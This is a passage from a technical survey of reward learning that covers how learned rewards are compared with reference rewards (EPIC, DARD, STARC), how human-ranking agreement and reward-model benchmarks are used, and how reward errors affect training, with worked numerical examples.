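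The amount of data also affects stability. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on votes for 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more collapsed. The small sets changed the model less overall. In one test, training improved results on other problems even though the initial majority was wrong on almost all of the 32 training problems, which fits Wilson and colleagues' account. The method is therefore safer for adapting a model to a small set of questions than for training it at length.

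Some remedies rely only on the model itself. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a method that also takes votes on rephrased versions of each question. The method remained stable in tests where performance with ordinary voting declined sharply. Wang and colleagues make the updates more conservative when the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it doesn't help when a wrong answer wins by a wide margin.

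Other remedies bring in outside information. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when to stop training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking answers with an external tool, so that a common wrong answer can be rejected before training reinforces it.

These checks need tasks whose answers software can verify, and voting needs answers that software can at least compare. He et al. note that many general tasks have no suitable rule for counting votes. For a robot arm, the software could count how often attempts follow the same route, but an arm that took the same route through the vase every time would get full reward.

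## Comparing a learned reward with a reference reward

To test a method for learning rewards, researchers often start from a known reward, called the reference reward. They use it to generate simulated comparisons, ratings or demonstrations, give the method only this feedback, and check how close the learned reward comes to the reference. The obvious measure, the difference between the two rewards at every step, can be misleading, as *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out. Multiplying a reward by a thousand makes the differences large without changing what an agent should do, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for success are almost equal but train opposite behaviour.

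### Scaling and potential shaping

Two kinds of change alter a reward's values but not which policy is best. One is *positive scaling*, which multiplies every reward by the same positive constant. This multiplies every return by that constant too, so the policies stay in the same order.

*Potential shaping* assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

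R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, so the potentials along the way cancel. If the potential is 0 when the task ends, shaping changes the return only by subtracting the starting state's potential, which no policy can influence. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping never changes which policies are best, and that adding anything else to a reward can change the best policy in some environment.

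Suppose a corridor has a start, a midpoint and an end, with a reward of 0 for the first step and 1 for the second. If the midpoint has a potential of 5, the other two states have a potential of 0, and there is no discounting, the rewards become 0 + 5 − 0 = 5 for the first step and 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 for the second. The total is still 1, but each step's reward has changed by 5, and the second step now has the lower reward.

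### What each kind of data leaves open

If two rewards would produce the same data, no learning method can tell them apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much about the reward remains undetermined for many kinds of data, assuming unlimited data from one fixed environment.

Besides scaling and shaping, a reward can be changed by *redistribution*, which is any change that preserves the average reward for each action. It matters when an action has uncertain results. Suppose a robot's action puts a cup on the left or right half of a shelf with equal probability. If the left half is worth 1 and the right half 0, the action is worth 0.5 on average. It is also worth 0.5 on average if the left half is worth −9 and the right half 10. Any change to the reward for a move that can't happen is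 also redistribution, because it doesn't affect the averages.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Choices of a demonstrator who makes costly errors exponentially less often | Shaping and redistribution |
| Exact returns of whole attempts | Shaping with a potential of 0 at the start |
| Comparisons of whole attempts, with Bradley-Terry errors | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states |
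| Comparisons of clips of any length, with Bradley-Terry errors | Only the rewards of impossible moves |
| Comparisons of clips, without errors | Scale, and in some environments much more |

The two kinds of data about whole attempts also do not determine the rewards of moves that no attempt can reach. Comparisons of clips determine more because a clip can be a single step. In the corridor, a judge who compares single steps would usually choose the second step under the original reward and the first step under the shaped reward.

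The last two rows differ because how often a Bradley-Terry judge errs reveals the size of each reward gap, as a learner's mistakes did in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' model. A judge who never errs reveals only the order. Suppose a broken cup is worth 0, a cup on a low shelf 1 and a cup on a high shelf 3. If reaching for the high shelf breaks the cup half the time, the attempt is worth 1.5 on average, so the robot should try the high shelf. If a cup on the low shelf were worth 2 instead, the robot should use the low shelf. An error-free judge ranks the three results the same way in both cases. Noisy comparisons have this advantage only if the judges' errors follow the assumed formula.

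Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent will work in the same environment and only needs the best policy. In that case, according to Skalse and colleagues, every kind of data in the table except error-free comparisons of clips is sufficient.

The ambiguity becomes dangerous when the environment changes. Suppose a robot learned −9 for the left half of the shelf and 10 for the right, and then gets a new gripper that always puts the cup on the left. The true reward for using the gripper is 1, but the learned reward is −9, so the robot would avoid it. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for learning from a demonstrator's choices. Whatever average values we choose for the actions whose effects have changed, some reward fits the original data perfectly and produces those values in the new environment. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state. Comparisons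 of clips would rule out the −9, but they don't determine the reward of any move that first becomes possible in the new environment either.

Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that picks the environment where an expert's next demonstration should be most informative. The method needed far fewer demonstrations than one that didn't choose the environment, but it works only with small environments and with rewards that are weighted sums of features.

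### Removing the shaping before comparing

A good distance between rewards should be 0 if they differ only by scaling and shaping. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this calls for a *pseudometric*, a distance that can be 0 between things that are not identical. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced one called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Its first stage converts each reward to a standard, or canonical, form:

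C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for randomly chosen states and actions, and E is the average over them. A potential at s lowers the reward for this step and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting that average from the reward removes the potential. The term for s′ cancels the potential at s′ in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

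The second stage takes a sample of steps and computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards, which ignores their scale. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for unrelated ones.

We can apply EPIC to the corridor by treating the three states as equally likely and setting the original reward to 0 for every move except the second step. The average reward is then 1/3 for leaving the midpoint, 0 for leaving either of the other states, and 1/9 over all nine moves. In the shaped version, the corresponding averages are −3, 5/3 and 1/9.

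| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 1 |
| Its canonical form | 0 + 1/3 − 0 − 1/9 = 2/9 | 1 + 0 − 1/3 − 1/9 = 5/9 |
| Shaped reward | 5 | −4 |
| Its canonical form | 5 − 3 − 5/3 − 1/9 = 2/9 | −4 + 5/3 + 3 − 1/9 = 5/9 |

The canonical forms are identical, so the EPIC distance is 0. Without the first stage, the correlation over these two steps would be −1 and the distance 1. Using only two steps exaggerates the contrast, because two points always have a correlation of 1 or −1. Over all nine moves, the raw distance is still 0.85.

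### What EPIC can predict

Comparing rewards directly can reveal errors that a trained policy hides. Suppose people want the cup on the shelf, or failing that on the table, but never on the floor. A learned reward that ranks the floor above the table trains the same policy as the correct one until the shelf is full. Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC limits the possible damage even in environments nobody has tested. If an agent follows the best policy for the learned reward, the reference reward it loses is at most

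16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖ is the typical size of the reference's rewards. K is at least 1, and it grows if the best policies often take steps that are rare in the sample. The bound shrinks to 0 as D does, but it is loose. With γ = 0.9, K = 1 and D = 0.05, it allows a loss of 8 times the typical reward, while earning the typical reward at every step gives a discounted return of only 10 times that reward.

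Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in practice on rewards learned for a simulated point that had to get around a wall to reach a goal. They measured each reward's distance from the reference using three samples of steps, then trained new policies in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. For these policies, higher returns are better.

| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert's steps | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
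|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, from states | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, from states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance from the reference reward predicted good policies in both mazes. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the original maze, so judging AIRL by those policies would have missed the problem with its rewards.

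Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make the test fail. It matches the reference everywhere except near a false goal on the other side of the wall, where it is higher than at the real goal. Random steps rarely reach that area and the expert never goes there, so the distance was tiny with either sample, and the error was detectable only with the mixture. Similarly, if no vase ever breaks in a sample, we can't use it to tell whether two rewards differ over broken vases.

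### Leaving out impossible moves

EPIC's averages include moves that can't happen, such as a jump from the start of the corridor straight to the end. Suppose a learned reward is correct for both real steps but gives −6 for this jump, which its training data never covered. Its canonical rewards for these steps are then 26/9 and 11/9, so the first step now ranks above the second. This raises the EPIC distance from the reference, measured over the two real steps, from 0 to 1.

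Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, identified this problem, with the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to pick more realistic moves:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that a random action can lead to from s, and S″ is one that a random action can lead to from s′. The correlation stage is the same as in EPIC.

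Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on a simulated arm that had to reach a target. Policies trained on the reference reward had an average return of 82.4.

| Reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped reference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 78.4 |
| Shaped reference, with noise on impossible moves | 0.53 | 0.00 | 83.4 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
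| Learned from comparisons | 0.17 | 0.06 | 32.8 |

EPIC put the reward learned from comparisons slightly closer to the reference than the reward learned from labels, although the policy trained on the comparison reward was much worse. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, but their distances differ by only 0.014, while the returns of the policies trained on them differ by 50 points. So DARD may help an engineer choose between rewards, but the engineer can't tell from a particular distance whether a reward is good enough.

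DARD needs a model of the environment and assumes the environment won't change much after the test. In these experiments, learned models worked nearly as well as accurate ones. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when neighbouring moves all have almost the same reward, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison. This happens, for example, when a robot's reward depends on its distance from a goal and the robot takes very short steps.

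### Bounding regret in both directions

Neither distance reliably measures how much an agent could lose by following the learned reward. EPIC's bound grows with the size of individual rewards, which may be large even when every policy earns nearly the same return. The bound can then exceed the difference in return between the best and worst policies. Wulfe and colleagues didn't provide a bound for DARD, and DARD's last term can still include impossible moves. If an agent in the corridor can stand still, S′ can be the start and S″ the end, so the term again includes the jump from start to end.

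Skalse and colleagues fixed both problems with STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances. One member standardises a reward with

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as random behaviour, and the average runs over the states that action a actually leads to. This removes both shaping and redistribution. STARC then divides the result by a measure of its overall size, which removes scaling, and takes the distance between the two standardised rewards.

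In the corridor with only forward steps, V under the original reward is 1 at the start, 1 at the midpoint and 0 at the end. The standardised rewards for the two steps are 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 and 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. They are also 0 for the shaped reward and for the reward with the bad jump, so STARC treats all three as equivalent. This is correct, because an agent that can only go forward has no choices for a reward to influence.

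Let J be a policy's expected return under the reference reward, and d the STARC distance between the reference and the learned reward. If the learned reward ranks policy B at least as high as policy A, then

J(A) − J(B) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d,

where U is a constant for the environment and the chosen distance. If U were 2, for example, a distance of 0.05 would limit the loss to a tenth of the range between the worst and best policies.

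Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For some pair of policies that the learned reward ranks in this way, the loss is at least L × (max J − min J) × d, where L is another constant. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and a distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically. Any other distance with upper and lower bounds of this kind differs from STARC by at most constant factors.

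Gleave and colleagues showed that no distance can provide a lower bound for every environment. If actions have no effect, no policy can do worse than another, however different the rewards are. STARC avoids this problem by measuring distance within one environment, so it has to be recalculated if the environment changes. EPIC was designed to cover such changes, but it includes impossible moves.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and 0.86 for the comparable version of STARC. Changing how size and distance are measured raised STARC's correlation to 0.87, but the same kind of change lowered EPIC's to 0.05 in one variant.

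STARC is harder to use in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm with continuous movement, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. Their estimate for a shaped copy of the reference was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the reference. The order is as expected, but anyone relying on the 0.90 alone would reject a reward equivalent to the reference. The theorems also assume a finite number of states and actions, which the arm doesn't have.

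### What to do without a reference

EPIC, DARD and STARC can't be calculated without a reference reward. They are useful for testing a learning method in experiments where researchers choose the reference and generate the feedback from it. A small distance then shows that the method can recover that reward from that kind of feedback. This result doesn't show that a reward learned from real people is correct, because nobody has the correct function to compare it with.

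Gleave and colleagues suggest two partial substitutes. If the true reward is available but impractical to evaluate often, researchers can use a limited number of evaluations to build a stand-in. The distance from a learned reward to the true reward is then at most its distance to the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance to the true reward. If the true reward isn't available at all, researchers can learn rewards with several methods or datasets and look for groups that are close together. Agreement between methods is some evidence that the learned rewards are right, but rewards learned from the same judges may share mistakes.

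### Using people's rankings as the standard

A newer approach compares a reward directly with a person's ranking of attempts. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call their measure the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It adapts a standard statistic for comparing rankings:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

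In one example, a reward gives a car 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes one time in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, more than the 0 for staying parked. Most people would rather leave the car parked. The reward matches their preferences on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The penalty for a crash would have to exceed 90 for staying parked to score higher than this driver.

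Scaling a reward does not change the coefficient, just as it does not change the three distances. Shaping also leaves the coefficient unchanged, but only if the attempts in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of states. Otherwise, shaping can raise one return more than the other.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used this coefficient to compare their learned rewards with reference rewards. They prefer it to training policies because training takes a lot of computation and tests only the behaviour that a reward ranks highest, while the coefficient covers all the attempts. But the coefficient gives every pair of attempts equal weight, whereas training pushes a policy towards whatever the reward ranks highest. If a reward ranks 100 attempts perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are in the wrong order and the coefficient is 0.96. A policy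 trained on this reward would still learn the behaviour in the worst attempt.

The number of rankings needed also seems to vary. In a small grid world where an agent has to eat and drink, Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients from 12 attempts (66 pairs) closely tracked those from 1,200 attempts. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested the coefficient on a racing game with up to 400 comparisons and found that it reliably predicted which trained agents the judge would prefer only once the dataset was large enough. The project's main experiments had collected at most 40 comparisons, probably too few for the coefficient to help much.

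Two small studies suggest that the coefficient helps engineers. In the grid world, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They picked the one that trained better policies 93% of the time when they could see the coefficients and 65% of the time when they couldn't. However, the "expert" ranking came from the same performance measure that determined which policies were better, so the study didn't test whether a person's own ranking would work as well.

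In the second study, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The standard came from a real person, one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of landings. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient, and 20% otherwise. With five or six people in each group, the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. Even with the coefficient, practitioners adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

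*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) uses agreement with rankings to build the reward itself. It defines a human-aligned reward as one that agrees with a given ranking of attempts. Its process turns a written task into measurable outcomes, uses some of them as parts of the reward, and narrows down the weights by collecting preferences and keeping only the weights that don't conflict with them.

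Muslimani, Du and colleagues instead turned the coefficient into a training loss called Soft-TAC. For each pair, the loss is

1 − tanh(α × gap),

where the gap is the return of the preferred attempt minus that of the other, and α controls how sharply the loss responds. Unlike the cross-entropy loss, which keeps growing with the size of a wrongly ranked gap, Soft-TAC's loss can't exceed 2 and is nearly flat for large gaps, so a few mistaken or unexplainable judgments have little influence.

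In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the reward had one adjustable weight, for progress along the track, and the training data ranked faster laps higher. Cross-entropy produced a weight of 0.5 because the pairs it couldn't fit counteracted the rest. Soft-TAC produced a weight of 7.0, and cars trained with it averaged 271 seconds a lap, compared with 278 for cross-entropy. The results were less clear with human judgments. On the spacecraft task, Soft-TAC's success rate was 70% and cross-entropy's was 50%, a difference that could be due to chance. On a simulated hopping robot, both losses led to returns of about 1,000, compared with 2,540 for the true reward.

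## Testing a learned reward on fixed data

A team that learns a reward from real people has no reference reward to compare it with, but it can run several checks before it trains a policy. The easiest is to count how often the reward agrees with judgments the team kept out of training. Scoring the reward on a public benchmark takes little more effort. The team can also have an engineer work out what the reward responds to, or ask people to confirm what it implies, but both checks take people's time.

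### Agreement with held-out judgments

Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred item scores higher, so guessing gives 50%. The highest possible accuracy is often below 100% because judges disagree. If 75% of judges prefer the better item in every pair, even a perfect reward agrees with only 75% of individual judgments. An accuracy of 73% would then be excellent, and 90% would suggest a mistake in the test.

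With 500 independent pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. When many pairs are drawn from a few trajectories, as in Tien and colleagues' experiments, a random split would put the same trajectories in both the training and the test data. Holding out whole trajectories, or whole prompts for a language model, avoids this overlap.

Accuracy also depends on where the items come from. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models for the same small language model, varying the share of prompts whose training pairs came from that language model instead of an existing dataset. Another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward and supplied all the labels.

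| Prompts with pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A team that looked only at the last column would choose the reward model in the bottom row, which is the worst at ranking its policy's outputs. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimization.

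### Why a low error is not enough

Suppose a reward model is right everywhere except in one state, which it scores 10 points too high. If that state makes up one in 1,000 test samples, the mean absolute error is only 0.01. Ranking accuracy barely changes either, since only about 0.2% of random pairs include the state. But a policy trained on this reward may learn to spend half its time in that state, and the average error over its behaviour would then be 5.

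The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let ε be the average error on the data, d(s) the share of the data in state s, and p(s) the share of time a policy spends there. Then

average error under the policy ≤ C × ε, where C is the largest value of p(s)/d(s).

In the example, C is 0.5/0.001 = 500 and ε is 0.01, so the limit is 5. Training can go wrong because the learned reward overrates the policy that training produces, underrates the best policy, or both. The loss in true reward per step is therefore at most ε times the sum of the two policies' values of C.

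If every state makes up at least one in 1,000 samples, C can't exceed 1,000, and an average error of 0.00005 guarantees a loss of at most 0.1. With a million states, at least one state must make up one in a million samples or fewer, so the same guarantee needs an error at least a thousand times smaller. If the data leave out a state that a policy can reach, even zero error on the data can't guarantee this.

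Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that, for a given data distribution, a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward with that error can produce a policy with high regret. They also showed that similar problems persist when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, as is common with language models.

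For language models, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) contains a similar bound, which combines the reward model's error on its own training data with a coverage coefficient that grows as the policy's outputs move away from those data. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses a bound of this type to choose which outputs to label. If rewards are bounded, the error is bounded too, but the coverage coefficient can be arbitrarily large, so the method focuses on coverage. It labels outputs that lie between those of a policy trained on the learned reward and those of a policy trained on the true reward. A team could choose its held-out pairs in the same way, to test the reward where mistakes matter most.

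### Public benchmarks

A public benchmark supplies comparisons that the team didn't have to collect. *RewardBench* (2024) pairs each prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, and covers chat, reasoning and safety. Later that year, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

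*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. In five of its six domains, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that scores the correct response above any given wrong one 90% of the time would get about 73% if its errors were independent, because it has to rank the correct response above all three wrong ones (0.9³ = 0.729).

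The sixth domain contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should exceed the gaps among the correct ones. The best reward model in the published results averaged 84% but scored only 66% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

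Malik and colleagues then checked whether these scores predict how well a reward model works in *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes several responses (here 16) and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-N performance on other tests was 0.87.

Scores predicted training results much less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO on 17 of the reward models. Reward models with very low scores produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Results dropped sharply if the reward model started from a different base model than the policy, or if its training prompts differed from the policy's. Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy at all. Malik and colleagues therefore advise teams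 to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

Best-of-N sampling is easier to predict than training because it leaves the policy unchanged and uses only the order of the rewards. Training also depends on how far apart the rewards are, and it moves the policy towards outputs that the benchmark may not contain.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

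Suppose a policy gives each of two responses half the time. Rewards of 1 and 0 have a variance of 0.25, while rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 have a variance of 0.0001. Both rewards rank the responses correctly, but the second gives the policy much less reason to change. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

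Here the bound is about 14 times higher for the second pair of rewards. Multiplying all rewards by 50 would fix this example, so variances can be compared only between rewards on the same scale. But a reward model can use its full range and still have low variance for a particular policy, if its rewards differ greatly only for responses that policy almost never gives.

Razin and colleagues added a sixth reward model to the five in their experiment, one that ranked every pair correctly but had much smaller gaps between rewards. It improved the policy far more slowly than the less accurate models. Across the six, the correlation with true improvement after one pass through the prompts was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy (on both kinds of output) had the highest correlation, at 0.94. There were only six models, and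 one was included to show that accuracy can mislead, so the negative correlation shouldn't be taken as typical.

High variance doesn't help if the reward is wrong. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it didn't produce the best true performance. Variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another. Measuring variance requires sampling some outputs from the policy, but no training.

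### Errors that harm, errors that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, examined which mistakes in a reward actually hurt training. A language model gives each possible output a number called a *logit*, and outputs with higher logits are more likely. In the simplest case, where outputs have no features in common, training changes the logit of output y at the rate

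π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. An output gains if it beats the average, but a common output gains faster than a rare one.

The next table applies the formula to the starting point of one of their simulations. The true reward gives V = 0. The altered reward wrongly gives the mediocre output the lowest possible score, so V is −0.9.

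| Output | Probability | True reward | Rate of change | Altered reward | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Each of three bad ones | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

Under the true reward, the mediocre output's logit grows eight times as fast as the best output's. In the simulation, the policy shifted its probability to the mediocre output and stalled there. With the altered reward, it shifted directly to the best output. Similarly, if an arm nearly always sweeps through the vase on its way to the shelf, a reward of 0.8 for that route may keep it from learning the one that earns 1.

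Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. The proof covers a single prompt and assumes exact gradients and outputs with unrelated features. If the mediocre output resembles the best one, a shift toward it doesn't necessarily delay reaching the best one.

Their analysis sorts errors by their effect on training:

| Error | Effect |
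|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because the policy may learn the bad output |
| A common bad output gets a middling score | Harmful, because the policy may stall there |
| An output gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Usually benign, unless it is the best output |
| A rare output gets a wrong score | Benign if training is short enough |
| A common mediocre output gets a low score | Beneficial if the best output is rarer |

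The guarantee in the entry for rare outputs depends on the length of training, so it is compatible with the example of the state that a policy seeks out. Suppose the reward is wrong by 2 points, the features have length 1, and the policy should stay within 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the policy that the true reward would produce. Shang and colleagues' formula then requires the mis-scored outputs to have a starting probability below about five in a million for one unit of training time, and below two in ten billion for two units. The formula is cautious, but it gives little reassurance about long training runs.

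The theory also applies to rewards that people write by hand. Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. When they rewarded only full success, the model learned both instructions in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

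### A measure that ignores harmless mistakes

Ordinary ranking accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues' *harm-aware accuracy* doesn't count a wrong ranking as a mistake if every rejected response scores below the policy's average reward for that prompt, which they estimate from ten samples. Suppose the preferred response scores 0.2, the rejected one 0.3, and the policy's average is 0.5. The ranking is wrong, but the measure ignores it because training will tend to make both responses less likely. This can leave out mistakes that matter, because the preferred response might be the best one available.

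Shang and colleagues tested the measure by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as a stand-in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. These figures used prompts from the policy's training set. When they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead, the correlations were negative.

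A team would use such a measure to choose a reward model. The table, calculated from the published results, shows how much of the best available improvement the team would lose by choosing the model that scores highest on each measure.

| Policy | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28% | 26% | 0% |
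| Llama-3.2-1B | 24% | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 25% | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6% | 3% | 3% |

Each of the first two measures in the table selects one reward model for all policies, so their columns compare two reward models, not the two measures in general. On OLMo, harm-aware accuracy selected a worse reward model than ordinary accuracy did because of a difference of 0.2 percentage points between the top two candidates.

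InternLM2-1.8B, one of the 13 reward models, shows why no single score can be enough. It correctly ranked 82.8% of pairs from the training prompts and was the best of the 13 for training OLMo. But it made the smaller Llama model so much worse that a GPT judge preferred the new version's answers less than 1% of the time. Ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on which policy will be trained, so it couldn't have predicted both results.

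### When people want different things

Benchmarks usually treat one response as better for everyone. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which both responses are good in general but only one addresses what a particular user cares about. Human raters scored the chosen responses at about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs and the rejected ones at about 1.5. The rejected responses also scored a little lower on general quality, so the pairs don't perfectly separate personal fit from general quality.

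The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, which had also generated the responses, reached 76% in its strongest domain. Most reward models were not given the user's history, which limits how well they could do, and adding the raw history to their input made them perform worse.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark ranks reward models in the same order as their performance in use. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO, while two versions of an older personalised benchmark had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor, but they compared only six reward models. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The narrow confidence intervals they report for each model's accuracy reflect the number of pairs and do not account for the small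 number of models.

The result depends heavily on InternLM2-1.8B, which was the least accurate of the six reward models but ranked second with both best-of-16 sampling and PPO. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. In the arts domain, PPO made the policy worse with four of the six models, although best-of-16 sampling improved results with all six.

### Looking at what the reward responds to

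Accuracy shows how often a reward is right on the test pairs, but not why. Inspection can reveal causal confusion, in which a reward relies on the wrong feature, before a new situation exposes it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, tried three techniques on rewards that take images as input:

- *Gradient saliency* computes how much the reward would change if each pixel changed slightly.
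- *Occlusion* blurs one region of the image at a time and records how much the reward changes. It suits images in which the relevant objects cover many pixels.
- *Counterfactual inputs* are images that an engineer edits by hand to test a specific guess, for example by removing an object.

Saliency and occlusion help an engineer guess what the reward depends on, and counterfactual inputs can confirm the guess. For the arm, the engineer might first check whether blurring the vase changes the reward, then replace the intact vase with a broken one, and then move the vase to the other side of the table.

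In one experiment, an agent in a small grid had to reach a goal block, which disappeared when the agent arrived. The true reward was 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, and the learned reward matched it closely. But the saliency map showed that the network ignored the image from before the move, which was needed to tell where the goal had been. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a simpler rule, giving 1 whenever no goal block was visible. When they removed the goal from the image, the learned reward was close to 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal. With two goals in the grid, reaching one of them gave a learned reward of about 0.

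In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward relied mostly on the score display. The display updates as soon as a point is scored, so the network could detect a change in those pixels without learning anything about the game. In Breakout, the display updates one step late, and the network relied on the ball instead.

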